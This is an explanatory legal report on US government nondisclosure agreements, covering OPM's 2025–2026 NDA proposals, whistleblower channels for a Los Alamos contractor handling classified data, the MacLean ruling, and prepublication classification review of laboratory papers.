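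OPM had not decided what should happen to people who refused to sign, and asked commenters for suggestions. But a February 2025 executive order had already directed it to treat a refusal to certify compliance with nondisclosure duties as a question of suitability, meaning whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for federal employment. OPM proposed a rule to do that in June 2025. An employee who refused to sign could therefore have been found unfit for federal employment, as well as losing access to files.

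The remedies for a breach were severe for an agreement about unclassified paperwork. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that objected to the proposal jointly with other organisations, quoted a clause in which the employee agreed that even a threatened breach would cause the agency irreparable harm. The agency could then seek a court order without proving actual damage. The form also warned that a false certification could lead to prosecution.

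For up to five years after leaving, former employees would have needed written approval before disclosing anything the agreement covered. Those who published without it could have lost their royalties, because the draft entitled agencies to seek "equitable relief", the class of court remedies that includes the constructive trust imposed on Frank Snepp. The government would have had a harder case against an ordinary civil servant, because the Supreme Court relied partly on the special trust that the CIA had placed in Snepp. Even so, few retired officials would want to take the risk of publishing a book without approval.

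### The reasons for the draft

OPM justified the draft by citing recent leaks. It said employees had disclosed planned immigration raids and the personal details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement staff. It also blamed federal employees for telling two newspapers about the January 2026 raid on Venezuela before it happened. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Retreats From Plan to Require Federal Workers to Sign NDAs* that the newspapers disputed this and said the disclosures came after the raid. OPM also pointed to the Supreme Court, which began using NDAs after someone leaked its draft abortion ruling in 2022. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, added in the agency's *OPM Prepares NDA for Federal Employees Handling Sensitive Information* that private employers routinely use such agreements.

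The most dangerous of these leaks are weak evidence that a new form is needed. Plans for a secret military raid would ordinarily be classified, so SF 312 would already cover them, and the Privacy Act already restricts the release of personnel records. The draft agreement would have added the most protection for internal government papers, such as agencies' comments on each other's proposals. OPM's two examples were press reports about its own plans, one to overhaul performance reviews and the other to gain broader authority to fire federal employees. It is reasonable to want officials to be able to criticise a draft rule in private, but the public also had an obvious interest in both plans, particularly the employees who would have had to sign the agreement.

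### The objections

Wagner (2026) reported in *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* that OPM received more than 30,000 comments, and Walker reported that most were opposed.

Many objections were about breadth. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER, 2026) argued that the definition could cover virtually everything inside an agency before the agency finalised a policy or published the information. OPM maintained that the draft only recorded employees' existing duties. Two unions, AFGE and AFSCME (2026), replied that the form would then be unnecessary, since agencies already tell their staff about those duties. OPM's best answer was that a single form would be more consistent than dozens of local ones. That is a fair point given the reviews of Justice and the NSA, but only if the single form is correct.

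The draft apparently lacked the full statement the law requires. It said it was "consistent with" whistleblower law, but Protect Democracy pointed out that it did not name the Office of Special Counsel as a permitted recipient of reports. OPM had thus left out the same words that were missing from 19 Justice Department documents, more than five years after Congress added them. Grassley also objected that the required statement was incomplete. The National Whistleblower Center stressed that the law requires specific text, so a general assurance about whistleblower rights is not enough (NWC 2026). If OPM had issued the draft unchanged, the anti-gag rider would, on its plain wording, have barred agencies from spending money to use it.

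Adding the missing words would not have answered Protect Democracy's deeper objection that the draft reversed the ordinary rule. The main whistleblower statute protects a federal employee who discloses serious wrongdoing, even publicly, unless the information is classified or a law specifically prohibits its release. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that an agency regulation is not a "law" for this purpose. Under the draft, employees could disclose covered information only if some law, rule or agency procedure authorised it, so an employee with evidence of waste would have needed a permission that the statute does not require.

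Someone who had already reported wrongdoing might also have feared that the agency would treat the report as a leak and their signature on the certification as a false statement. The safest course would then have been to tell managers about the report before signing, which few whistleblowers would want to do.

The constitutional argument is less certain. Protect Democracy relied on a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on federal employees accepting fees for speeches and articles, because the ban discouraged so much speech in advance. The group called the draft a prior restraint, a restriction that operates before anyone speaks and that courts presume unconstitutional. But it acknowledged that the Supreme Court had not applied the full doctrine to government employees, and the government could cite *Snepp*. The vagueness argument looks stronger, because Judge Gasch found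 the single word "classifiable" too vague in 1988 and the draft's definition was much looser.

*NDA proposal for feds draws scrutiny on Capitol Hill* (Wagner, 2026) reported in June that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had expressed "serious concern" about the proposal's effect on whistleblowers. Opponents in Congress introduced one bill in September and another in November. The November bill, from Krishnamoorthi and fellow Democrat Greg Landsman, would bar the administration from using federal funds to finalise or implement the plan (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*). It relies on the same power over spending that Congress used against SF 189 in 1987.

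### The December 2026 version

OPM released a much narrower form in early December. Scott (2026), in *Over 31,000 Public Comments Later, Federal Employee Disclosure Form Still Draws Criticism*, reported that OPM finalised it on 7 December, while Walker, writing that day, called it a new proposal. Scott is probably right, because his article describes guidance to agencies on how to use the form and how to handle employees who refuse.

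| | May draft | December form |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement | Acknowledgment and Certification of Nondisclosure Obligations |
| Information covered | All non-public, confidential or proprietary information | Material the employee knows a law, presidential order, agency rule or other enforceable policy protects |
| Former employees | Written approval needed for up to five years | Five-year rule removed |
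| Use by agencies | Optional | Optional |
| Refusal to sign | OPM asked for suggestions | Possible loss of access to sensitive material, reassignment or discipline |

OPM answered its critics by promising that the form would not "create any new classification authority, withholding authority, or restriction on protected disclosures". It also told agencies to combine the form with training on whistleblower rights, Scott reported. Limiting the form to material that employees know is protected is an improvement, because they no longer have to guess whether an unpublished memo is secret. However, the form still lists agency rules and policies among the sources of protection, so an agency that wants more secrecy can write a broader policy and hold its staff to it.

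Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the civil service, still thought the form was redundant and likely to discourage lawful disclosures. Changing its title from "agreement" to "certification" does not exempt it from the rules on the required statement, so a federal employee who receives it should check it like any other government NDA.

### Whether it could reach laboratory contractors

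The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the draft as a template for "covered employees and contractors" with routine access to sensitive systems or protected information, but it wrote the May notice for federal employees. OPM claimed an exemption from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which regulates the government's collection of information from the public, on the ground that the form would go to current federal employees acting within the scope of their jobs. That reasoning doesn't fit someone who works for Triad, and Pruitt has no federal personnel file for a signed copy.

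If the Department of Energy adopts the December form, it can give it to the federal chemist at NETL and to the federal employees who oversee the weapons laboratories. To get Pruitt to sign, the department would have to do more, such as make the form a condition of access to one of its databases or ask Triad to collect signatures. Either way, the form would be a government agreement, so she would have to rely on the rider and section 115 of the WPEA, not on the contractor confidentiality ban. If she refused to sign, the department could keep her out of the database, but only Triad could reassign or discipline her.

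## Deciding where a bound employee may take a report of wrongdoing

If Joan Pruitt finds evidence of wrongdoing at Los Alamos, the required statement in her SF 312 won't help her choose whom to tell. The statement doesn't change other laws, so any right to report must come from them. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* lists the laws that control the department's own agreements. The whistleblower laws on that list cover federal employees and members of the armed forces, and the rest restrict disclosure. Pruitt is a physicist employed by a contractor, so she has to rely on item 4 of the statement, "any other whistleblower protection", and on the separate laws Congress has passed for people like her.

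She also needs to know whether the law would protect her if Triad retaliated, because a disclosure can comply with her agreement and still leave her unprotected. For example, telling a newspaper about unclassified waste does not breach SF 312. But the main laws and programmes that compensate contractor staff for retaliation (41 U.S.C. 4712, the department's contractor employee protection programme and the Energy Reorganization Act) are designed for reports to officials, Congress or the employer, so she could not count on them after going to the press.

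### Three questions, in order

1. What kind of information does the report contain?
2. May this recipient have it?
3. By what channel will it travel?

SF 312 restricts only classified information. If Pruitt's report contains none, she can't breach the agreement by making it, although she still has to check for UCNI and other controlled information. She can't rely on markings, because SF 312 also covers unmarked classified information. Splitting a report often helps. An invoice for a test that nobody ran may be unclassified even if the claimed results are Restricted Data, and a report containing only the invoice can go to many more people.

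If the report contains classified information, paragraph 3 of SF 312 requires the employee to verify that the recipient is authorised to receive it before she discloses it, however senior the recipient is.

She can also make an unauthorised disclosure by sending her report to the right recipient through the wrong channel. She can email the invoice to the Department of Energy inspector general's ordinary complaints address, but not the test results. The Office of Special Counsel warns that its online portal cannot take classified information. Some watchdogs have a secure alternative. The DoD Inspector General's *Classified Complaints*, for example, describes separate hotline pages on classified networks. Under the Defense Department's archived *FAQ for Whistleblowers*, only authorised couriers may carry classified papers to Congress, and an approved House or Senate office must receive them.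 Pruitt's first contact with anyone should therefore be a request for a secure meeting that leaves out the substance of her report.

### The disclosure law for defence work

The law that fits Pruitt best is 10 U.S.C. 6242, in the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*. Congress enacted it in 1999 as section 3164 of a defence act and moved it to its present place in December 2025, so older guidance cites it as 42 U.S.C. 7239 or 50 U.S.C. 2702. It protects employees of the Department of Energy and its contractors who work in defence activities and disclose classified information to any of these recipients:

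- a member of a congressional committee with primary responsibility for overseeing the part of government concerned
- a staff member of such a committee who has the appropriate clearance
- the Department of Energy's inspector general
- the FBI
- any other part of the government that the Secretary of Energy designates

The employee must reasonably believe that the information is direct and specific evidence of a violation of law or federal regulation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress about a material fact. This list does not include danger to public health or safety, although the main law for federal employees does. Pruitt would therefore need to connect a classified safety problem to one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, such as a breach of a safety regulation.

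She must also get guidance from the inspector general before making the disclosure, even to Congress. The Department of Energy's *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001) sets out the procedure. She submits every marked document, and every unmarked one from a classified or controlled subject area, to the inspector general, who sends them to the department's classification office to determine their status. If she plans to make the disclosure orally, she must describe in detail what she intends to say. The inspector general also checks whether her chosen recipient has the right access.

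This procedure's one real advantage for her is that the 2001 rule lets her get documents for Congress reviewed through the inspector general. Normally the laboratory's own classification officer, who may work for Triad, would have to review them. The rule also requires both the inspector general's office and the department's classification office to protect her identity, as far as the law allows.

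### Who can receive a report

Pruitt can discuss classified wrongdoing with a supervisor who has the required clearance and needs the information to do their job. A supervisor on the same project usually meets both conditions, but a personnel manager or company lawyer may not. Section 6242 does not list supervisors as recipients, so telling one does not give her that law's protection.

**An inspector general** is the safest starting point for a classified report, because section 6242 names the Department of Energy's inspector general and the employee has to go to that office for guidance anyway. She still has to use a secure channel, and the investigator who takes the report needs access to that kind of information.

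Pruitt can't take her report to the **Office of Special Counsel**. The office's *Who Can File a Disclosure of Wrongdoing Complaint* lists contractors among those whose disclosures fall outside its jurisdiction. A federal chemist at NETL can report there, and federal law protects that chemist from retaliation for doing so. The required statement in Pruitt's agreement may therefore mention an office that will not accept her report.

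**A committee of Congress with cleared staff.** POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* explains that members of Congress can access classified information without a clearance because of their office. Their staff need clearances. For a report about nuclear weapons, the relevant committees probably include the two armed services committees, which receive the department's annual report on retaliation investigations under section 6242. Pruitt should ask the inspector general to confirm both the committee and the particular aide.

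**A member outside the committee.** Members of Congress do not hold security clearances. Under section 6242, whether a member can receive Pruitt's report depends on whether they sit on a committee that oversees the department. Her own representative may not, and their office may have nobody who can handle the material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each House member may have at most two cleared personal staff, who cannot have access to sensitive compartmented information. House members must also swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow, while senators take no such oath. Neither having cleared staff nor taking the oath makes a member an authorised recipient for Pruitt. She can tell her representative, without classified details, that she has a report and wants help getting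 it to the right committee. That committee may then share it with other members under its own rules.

A federal employee has somewhat wider protection. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8)(C), an agency may not retaliate for a disclosure of wrongdoing to Congress if the information is unclassified, or if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. The provision does not limit "Congress" to particular committees. It may not clearly cover Restricted Data, which is classified by subject under the Atomic Energy Act rather than by an agency head's decision, so a federal chemist would be unwise to rely on it when disclosing a weapon design. The Department of Energy is more cautious still. In its guidance, it tells federal employees that disclosures of legally secret information are protected only if they go to an inspector general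 or the Office of Special Counsel.

No version of SF 312 lets a signer give classified information to a journalist, however serious the wrongdoing. A federal employee who gives a journalist unclassified information may have statutory protection, and *MacLean* is the leading case on the limits of that protection.

### Extra conditions for Restricted Data

A clearance does not give access to every classified file. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* order treats it as a decision that a person is eligible for classified information or for "particular types or categories" of it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Q clearance*, Top Secret and Secret Restricted Data, which cover nuclear information, usually require a Q clearance, while the lower L clearance is enough for Confidential Restricted Data and Secret National Security Information. A person with an L clearance can read a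 Secret military plan but not a Secret nuclear weapon design.

Some information requires authorisation beyond the clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations requires Pruitt to verify, before disclosing anything, that the recipient has any special access needed for weapon data, sensitive compartmented information or a special access programme (a project with its own list of approved people). She must also prepare her report on approved equipment, copy it on an approved copier and send it by secure means.

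An FBI agent or congressional aide may be a permitted recipient and still lack access to the particular data. Pruitt cannot check this herself, which is the best practical reason for having the inspector general do it.

### Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal stationed in Las Vegas. In July 2003 his employer, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), briefed its marshals on an al-Qaeda plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later it sent him a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. He thought the cancellation was dangerous, and illegal because a federal statute required marshals on high-risk flights.

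MacLean first asked a supervisor, who told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security, where an agent told him that nothing could be done. He told a reporter at MSNBC only after these two attempts. After the story came out, several members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and the TSA reversed them within 24 hours.

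The TSA did not know who had disclosed the text message until 2004, when MacLean appeared on television in disguise to criticise the agency's dress code and colleagues recognised his voice. He admitted the disclosure during the investigation, and the agency fired him in April 2006. The message was "sensitive security information", which TSA regulations prohibited employees from disclosing, but it was not classified.

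MacLean relied on the main statute protecting federal whistleblowers, which excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and disclosures of information that an executive order specifically requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. Only the first exclusion was in dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that it did not apply.

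The government argued that the regulations were "law". Chief Justice Roberts replied that Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section, including once in the sentence at issue, but had written only "law" in the exception. The other exception requires action by the President, so it would be odd if an agency could trigger this one alone. Under the government's reading, an agency could also defeat the whole statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The government's lawyer had also weakened its argument by telling the appeals court that the phrase in the exception "means statute".

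The government also relied on the statute behind the regulations, under which the TSA "shall prescribe regulations prohibiting" disclosures that its head decides would be detrimental to transport security. The majority held that this "does not prohibit anything", because it only authorises the agency to create a prohibition. The statute does not distinguish between disclosures that name flights and those that don't, but the government conceded that an employee could reveal that marshals would be absent from important flights without naming the flights. Roberts cited this concession as evidence of how much the agency decides.

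Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, agreed that a regulation is not "law" but thought the statute itself prohibited the disclosure. She reasoned that the word "shall" gave the TSA no choice about whether to issue a ban, and that Congress can't list every document it wants to protect. A 1978 Senate report gave her view some support. As an example of a statute that would defeat whistleblower protection, it cited one that merely made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods. But the majority's rule is easier for employees to use, because they can read a statute and see whether it contains a prohibition.

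Before the ruling, the Justice Department (2014) had warned of "disastrous consequences" if people publicised and exploited information of this kind, which it argued could not practicably be classified. The government also objected to letting 60,000 employees judge whether the information should stay secret, when most of them would not know the reasons for a security decision. The Supreme Court accepted that these concerns were legitimate but left them to Congress, which could amend the statute, and to the President, who could issue an executive order. It sent the case back for a decision on whether MacLean met the other conditions for protection.

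### What MacLean means for controlled laboratory information

*MacLean* does not exempt employees from the secrecy rules for classified information. The executive order exception covers National Security Information, and the Atomic Energy Act itself makes it an offence to disclose Restricted Data. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the Act and its 1946 predecessor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

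UCNI is a much closer case. The U.S. Code directs the Secretary of Energy to issue the regulations or orders necessary to prohibit its unauthorised dissemination, but "only if and to the extent" that disclosure could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on public safety or national defence by making theft, sabotage or illegal weapons production significantly more likely. The TSA statute has nearly the same structure. Congress names the subject, but an official decides what to prohibit, and the civil penalty is for violating the Secretary's regulation or order. On the majority's reasoning, disclosing UCNI is therefore probably not "specifically prohibited by law".

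The government could reply that this statute is more specific, since it names facility designs, security measures and certain declassified weapon information. That would help if a court thought the TSA statute had failed for vagueness. But the Supreme Court ruled as it did because the TSA statute contained no prohibition, and it did not decide whether that statute was specific enough.

Whether the exception applies to other kinds of CUI depends on the legal source behind the marking. The Trade Secrets Act, for example, itself makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, so the exception would probably apply to an industrial partner's secret process. It would not apply to a memo that is CUI only because of a regulation or a government-wide policy. Export-controlled data has to be checked separately because several statutes and sets of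 regulations cover it.

Even where *MacLean* helps, it helps only federal employees, so Pruitt could not use it. A federal chemist at NETL who gave a newspaper evidence of a dangerous security gap could use it to contest a dismissal, but the whistleblower statute deals with personnel actions and does not expressly cancel the civil penalty for disseminating UCNI.

She has better options within the government. The UCNI access rules, as reprinted by FindLaw, give members of Congress and their personal staff routine access if they need the information for official duties. Her representative's office may be allowed to receive the UCNI she wants to report, even though it could not take her classified test results. But section 6242 also covers UCNI, so to get that law's protection she must still go through the inspector general and choose a recipient on the law's list.

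### Four reports Pruitt might make

Suppose Pruitt discovers that Triad billed the government for weapon component tests that nobody carried out, and that a Triad manager gave Congress false results. She also learns that an alarm in the plutonium building has not worked for months. The alarm's weaknesses are UCNI.

| Information | Recipient and channel | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified invoices, with no controlled information | Department of Energy inspector general, by ordinary email | No breach | SF 312 does not restrict the invoices, and Triad may not use its own agreement to stop the report |
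| Restricted Data showing that the results were false | Cleared aide on an oversight committee, in a secure room, after guidance from the inspector general | No breach, if the aide's access and need to know check out | The aide is an authorised recipient under section 6242, and a false statement to Congress is on its list of wrongdoing |
| The same Restricted Data | Her own representative, who is not on an oversight committee, at a local office | Breach | She has no official verification that the representative may receive it, and the channel is not secure |
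| UCNI about the broken alarm | Journalist, by phone | No breach of SF 312, but a violation of the UCNI rules | The information is unclassified, but the journalist has no authorised access and *MacLean* does not protect contractor staff |

If the federal chemist made the fourth report, it would still violate the UCNI rules, but the chemist would have a good argument against being fired. The third report would be risky for either of them.

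### Whether protected channels lead back to the department

The obvious criticism of these channels is that they send a complaint about an institution back to that institution. MacLean tried two official routes without success, but a news story changed the policy in a day. The Office of Special Counsel has no independent power to investigate disclosures, according to its *Disclosure of Wrongdoing Overview*, but it can require the head of the agency to investigate. It then sends the agency's report, the whistleblower's comments and its own assessment to the President and the oversight committees.

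Pruitt's position is worse in this respect. The department's inspector general advises her, its classification office reviews her documents, and its Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates if Triad retaliates. The Secretary of Energy then decides whether to order a remedy. If she is complaining about a decision by the Secretary's own staff, she has good reason to worry about who will learn of the complaint before Congress does.

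The argument for limiting reports containing classified facts to cleared recipients is that nobody can take back a weapon design after a newspaper prints it, and an employee who correctly identifies wrongdoing may still misjudge which details are dangerous. Somebody has to check the recipient's access, and the department has the records to do it. An inspector general is also more independent than a manager, and members of the oversight committees work for a different branch of government.

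That is a convincing reason to limit who may receive Restricted Data. It is a weaker reason for letting the department control reports to Congress, since the House and Senate have their own security offices that could arrange a secure meeting and confirm an aide's clearance. It does not apply to the unclassified invoices, which Pruitt can send to the inspector general or a member of Congress without asking the department first.

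## Getting a laboratory paper cleared for publication

Joan Pruitt must have a paper on plutonium checked for classified information before she sends it to a journal, although she can email an unclassified invoice to an inspector general without asking anyone. The nuclear classification regulations (10 CFR Part 1045) require the check. The Department of Energy's 2014 classification order (475.2B) sets out who does it, and each laboratory adds its own procedure.

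No later order appears to have replaced 475.2B, though Pruitt should check which version is in Triad's contract. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, would have ended the regulations in Part 1045 on 13 July 2031 unless the department extended them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, nuclear secrets would still be classified under the Atomic Energy Act, but authors would lose the deadlines that the regulations set for headquarters.

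### Which papers need a review

Order 475.2B requires a review before public release if a document is in a "classified subject area", which the Department of Energy defines as a subject for which it has issued classification guidance. A manuscript that contains no classified information therefore still needs a review if the department has issued guidance on its topic. Public release includes posting on an open website and speaking to an audience that includes members of the public, so conference slides need a review just as the paper does.

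For documents that stay inside the laboratory, the order requires a review only if they potentially contain classified information. UCOR's *all materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed* is stricter and requires a review even for unclassified material in such an area. That must take up reviewers' time with harmless documents, but authors don't have to judge for themselves what "potentially" means.

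Reusing old material can also require a new review. If Pruitt extracts a chapter marked unclassified from a classified report, she can circulate it internally as it stands, but she needs a review before publishing it.

*A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula 2018) describes how one laboratory applies these rules. Another contractor ran Los Alamos at the time, so some details may have changed under Triad. The laboratory's Classification Office handled public release reviews itself instead of delegating them to derivative classifiers. The only exception was for papers within a "Designated Unclassified Subject Area", which could skip the Classification Office if their authors used the laboratory's online release system, the Review and Approval System for Scientific and Technical Information (RASSTI).

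Internal documents needed less review. A web page that only laboratory staff could open needed approval from one derivative classifier, and purely administrative email needed no approval.

### How a derivative classifier checks a draft

Pruitt can keep her draft as a working paper for 180 days after her last change. A derivative classifier must review it after that, or earlier if she files it permanently or sends it outside the group developing it. Sending it for classification review doesn't count as sending it outside the group, because the Code of Federal Regulations treats that as part of producing the document.

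The derivative classifiers at Los Alamos are nearly always senior scientists or engineers. Each needs a Q clearance, a nomination from a manager and a pass in a test, which they retake every two years. The handbook has them work through a draft roughly as follows:

1. Check that the subject is within their expertise and their written authority. If it isn't, they pass the draft to someone else.
2. Look for information that belongs to another agency or a foreign government, and find out which guide covers it.
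3. Compare the draft with the current classification guides, which list topics and give the classification of each.
4. Consider how someone could use the information, what a reader could infer from it, and whether it becomes classified in combination with other facts.
5. Decide the level and category of the whole document, its title and its abstract.
6. If nothing is classified, look for UCNI and other controlled information.

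A document takes the highest level and the highest category found anywhere in it. If one paragraph contains Secret National Security Information and another contains Confidential Restricted Data, the whole paper becomes Secret Restricted Data, even though no single sentence in it has that classification.

Pruitt can't do the third step herself, because only derivative classifiers may hold the guides. Other staff can read extracts that explain the reasons for classification in general terms. The restriction makes sense, because a detailed list of what is secret would help a spy. But it leaves authors dependent on the classifier to explain why a sentence failed, and makes it hard to plan a paper around the rules.

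The guides also leave room for judgement. A fact is not cleared just because a guide doesn't mention it. If two topics describe a fact equally well but assign it different levels, the classifier must use the stricter level until someone resolves the conflict.

The order bars penalties against classifiers for a wrong decision, including releasing too much, if the decision was within their authority and based on a reasonable reading of the guidance. Sinkula warns that marking a document too high counts as misclassification. These rules should make reviewers less defensive, but a reviewer in doubt must still choose secrecy for the time being.

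### When headquarters has to decide

If no guidance fits the draft, the question goes to the laboratory's classification officer, who manages its classification programme and must have relevant scientific or technical training or experience. If the officer doesn't know of another guide that applies, the question goes through the department's field office to the Office of Classification at headquarters.

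The office's director then has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance classifies the information. If it doesn't, the director must decide whether the information is Restricted Data and report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. Everyone must protect the document as at least Secret in the meantime. The order's review requirements set no similar deadline for the laboratory's own reviewers, so an author with a conference date should submit early.

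The director considers more than the danger. The Code of Federal Regulations lists these factors:

- whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would make the system look foolish
- whether it would help someone to defeat US weapons
- whether it would help another country or terrorists to acquire or improve nuclear weapons
- whether publishing it would harm foreign relations
- whether publishing it would benefit public debate, education or economic growth
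- whether publishing it would save a government programme money or improve public acceptance of it

A laboratory classifier who is in doubt about a document protects it, but headquarters cannot classify new information if there is significant doubt about whether it should be secret. An author with a truly new result may therefore get a more favorable answer from headquarters, if the paper can wait three months.

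### Information that is already public

Suppose Pruitt finds a figure for a plutonium alloy in a foreign journal and wants to cite it. Publication does not declassify the figure, so she needs a review first. Under eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, if an unauthorised release is authoritative or credible enough, the department's head of environment, health, safety and security will consider declassifying the information, but does not have to declassify it.

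The ban on confirming published secrets also covers nuclear information that staff only suspect is classified. The department calls this its "no comment" policy. At Los Alamos the policy also covers denials, because if staff denied false reports and declined to comment on true ones, anyone could work out which were true.

The policy can make peer review awkward. If a referee asks Pruitt why her curve stops just short of a pressure at which another group has published data, she may not be allowed to say whether the other group is right or whether the subject is classified. She would do better to ask the Classification Office for a reply before answering the journal.

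Classification markings on a public document also don't establish whether its contents are classified. A document on the internet stamped "Secret" may have been declassified decades ago, and an unmarked one may contain Restricted Data. Los Alamos classifiers can treat information as unclassified if it is identical to something the government has officially released, but they cannot assume that a congressional hearing counts as an official release.

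Readers learn more from a figure when it comes from a weapons laboratory, because they will assume that its author could have checked it. That justifies reviewing what Pruitt cites, despite the objection that a student with no clearance can repeat the same figure freely while the person who knows most about it cannot. It is a poor reason for keeping a fact secret long after every specialist has accepted it, and the regulations partly reflect this. Headquarters has to consider how widely known a fact is before classifying it. In a subject that the department has already declassified, the director cannot classify new information that has spread widely in the open literature.

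### Unclassified facts that become classified together

A paper can also fail review when every sentence in it would pass alone. The rules distinguish two ways this can happen.

In classification by association, a few facts combine into a classified statement. For example, one paragraph might report that a laboratory tested an alloy at an unusual temperature, and another might mention that a part in a particular weapon must survive that temperature. If the part's material is secret, the two paragraphs together may reveal it. A derivative classifier can decide whether the combination is classified by using a guide topic that covers the combined statement.

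In classification by compilation, a large number of similar facts may be worth protecting because of how they were selected or arranged, or because the set is complete. A full table of measurements of an alloy could save another country years of experiments, even though any one of them might be harmless. A derivative classifier may classify a compilation only if a topic in a classification guide covers it. Otherwise, headquarters must make the decision for Restricted Data, and an original classifier must make it for National Security Information.

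Classification by compilation is harder on authors because no single paragraph is classified on its own, so the paragraphs are never marked individually. Pruitt can't fix the paper by deleting marked passages. She has to ask the reviewer how much to remove, and the reviewer may not have a precise answer.

Splitting the paper in two may not work either. Sinkula gives the rule, which the handbook calls the "Keystone Principle", that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If Pruitt names the alloy in one journal and the temperature in another, a reader can still combine them. A reviewer would need to know about the earlier paper to notice this, so Pruitt should list related publications when she submits.

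Someone can also create a classified association in an email exchange by replying to an unclassified message with a fact that is unclassified on its own.

### Checks for controlled information, exports and patents

Approval from a derivative classifier doesn't fully clear a paper. At Los Alamos, the classifier can rule on UCNI only if they are also an authorised UCNI reviewing official. They can identify information as "Official Use Only", the marking that CUI is replacing, only when a classification guide covers it. If no guide covers it, the author, their manager or the programme that owns the information has to decide.

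The handbook expressly bars derivative classifiers from checking for export-controlled data in that role, so someone else has to do it. An unclassified paper on a furnace for casting metal, for example, might still describe equipment that needs an export licence. Papers are also checked separately for personal information.

Computer code has its own procedure. Los Alamos gives each program a number beginning with "LA-CC" and must meet the department's special requirements before releasing the code. An author who wants to publish software with a paper should start this process when submitting the manuscript, because approval of the paper does not cover the program.

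In many countries, inventors can't patent an invention they have already published, so Pruitt should report any invention to the laboratory before she submits the paper. Under its web publishing rules, Berkeley Lab sent scientific documents through its patent department before staff posted them.

A patent application can also lead to a classification review. The Office of Classification makes sure that someone reviews applications and invention reports covered by the Atomic Energy Act. The reviewers decide whether the government should control the invention as Restricted Data or bar the inventor from disclosing it through a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

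### The release number and the public archive

When Los Alamos approves a work for unlimited public release, it assigns the work a number beginning with "LA-UR". An archived library page, *What are LA-URs?*, lists journal articles, books, talks, videos and web postings among the works that receive one. Many later appear in journals, but others are published only as LA-URs, and people cite them by number.

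The number shows that the laboratory approved a particular version of the paper. If a referee asks for two more graphs, the approval may not cover them, and Pruitt should submit the revised manuscript again. Approval also does not mean that Los Alamos agrees with the paper. According to the release notice on the classifiers' handbook, itself an LA-UR document, the laboratory supports a researcher's right to publish but does not endorse the viewpoint or guarantee that the work is technically correct.

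The paper finally goes to the Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which collects the results of research that the department funds and puts the unclassified ones online. OSTI assigns its own identifier. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How to Get an LA-UR*, a talk on the release system, has the release number LA-UR-17-26023 and the OSTI number 1372821. Pruitt should keep both numbers for her paper, because the LA-UR number is her evidence that the laboratory approved the release and the OSTI number helps readers find the paper.

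Clearance is not always final, because a classifier can later raise a technical report's classification. Order 475.2B then requires the classifier to notify OSTI, the report's originator and the classification officer within 75 days.

### The intelligence office's separate review

The department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence runs another review, for people whose access to classified intelligence the department sponsored. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process*, the duty to submit work for review lasts for life and covers current and former holders of that access, including people from other agencies, Congress and the courts.

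This review covers only what people write in a personal capacity. If Pruitt joins an intelligence project, a paper she writes for her job goes through the laboratory's release system, but a novel she writes about the project at home goes to the intelligence office. The office's list of personal works that may need review also includes speeches, social media posts, book reviews and résumés, so a former employee may have to submit a job application that describes their intelligence work.

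The office follows the 2024 intelligence directive's test of what a fully informed person might reasonably think. Works are exempt if they contain no information about the department or the intelligence agencies, and none that the author gained through a connection with them. The office lists gardening, cooking, sports and crafts as examples of exempt subjects.

| Work | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
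| Paper on plutonium, written as part of a laboratory job | The laboratory's classification office |
| Retired weapons scientist's memoir about plutonium experiments, with no intelligence content | The department's Office of Classification, or an official it has authorised |
| Former intelligence analyst's novel based on a classified project | The intelligence office |
| The same analyst's cookbook | Nobody |

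A memoir that covers both weapon experiments and foreign intelligence may need two reviews, because the intelligence office's approval does not replace the review that the nuclear regulations require.

Authors must send the complete, final text and state the intended audience or publisher and any deadline. The office does not accept drafts or partial works. This is inconvenient for authors whose publishers want sample chapters, because sending those chapters is a disclosure to people without access.

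The office asks authors to allow up to 30 days for review, or 90 for longer works. The review may take longer if the office consults other agencies, each of which has 15 days to reply. If the office refuses permission, it identifies the passages that led to the refusal, and the author has 60 days to appeal.

Two of the requirements go beyond keeping secrets. Reviewers check that the text is unclassified and "appropriate for public release", which they could interpret as ruling out material that is merely embarrassing. Authors must also supply written approval from any current or former department staff they name. That protects colleagues whose intelligence work is not public, but it lets a manager refuse to be named in a memoir that criticises them. A rule limited to people whose role is classified would protect the secrets while restricting criticism much less.

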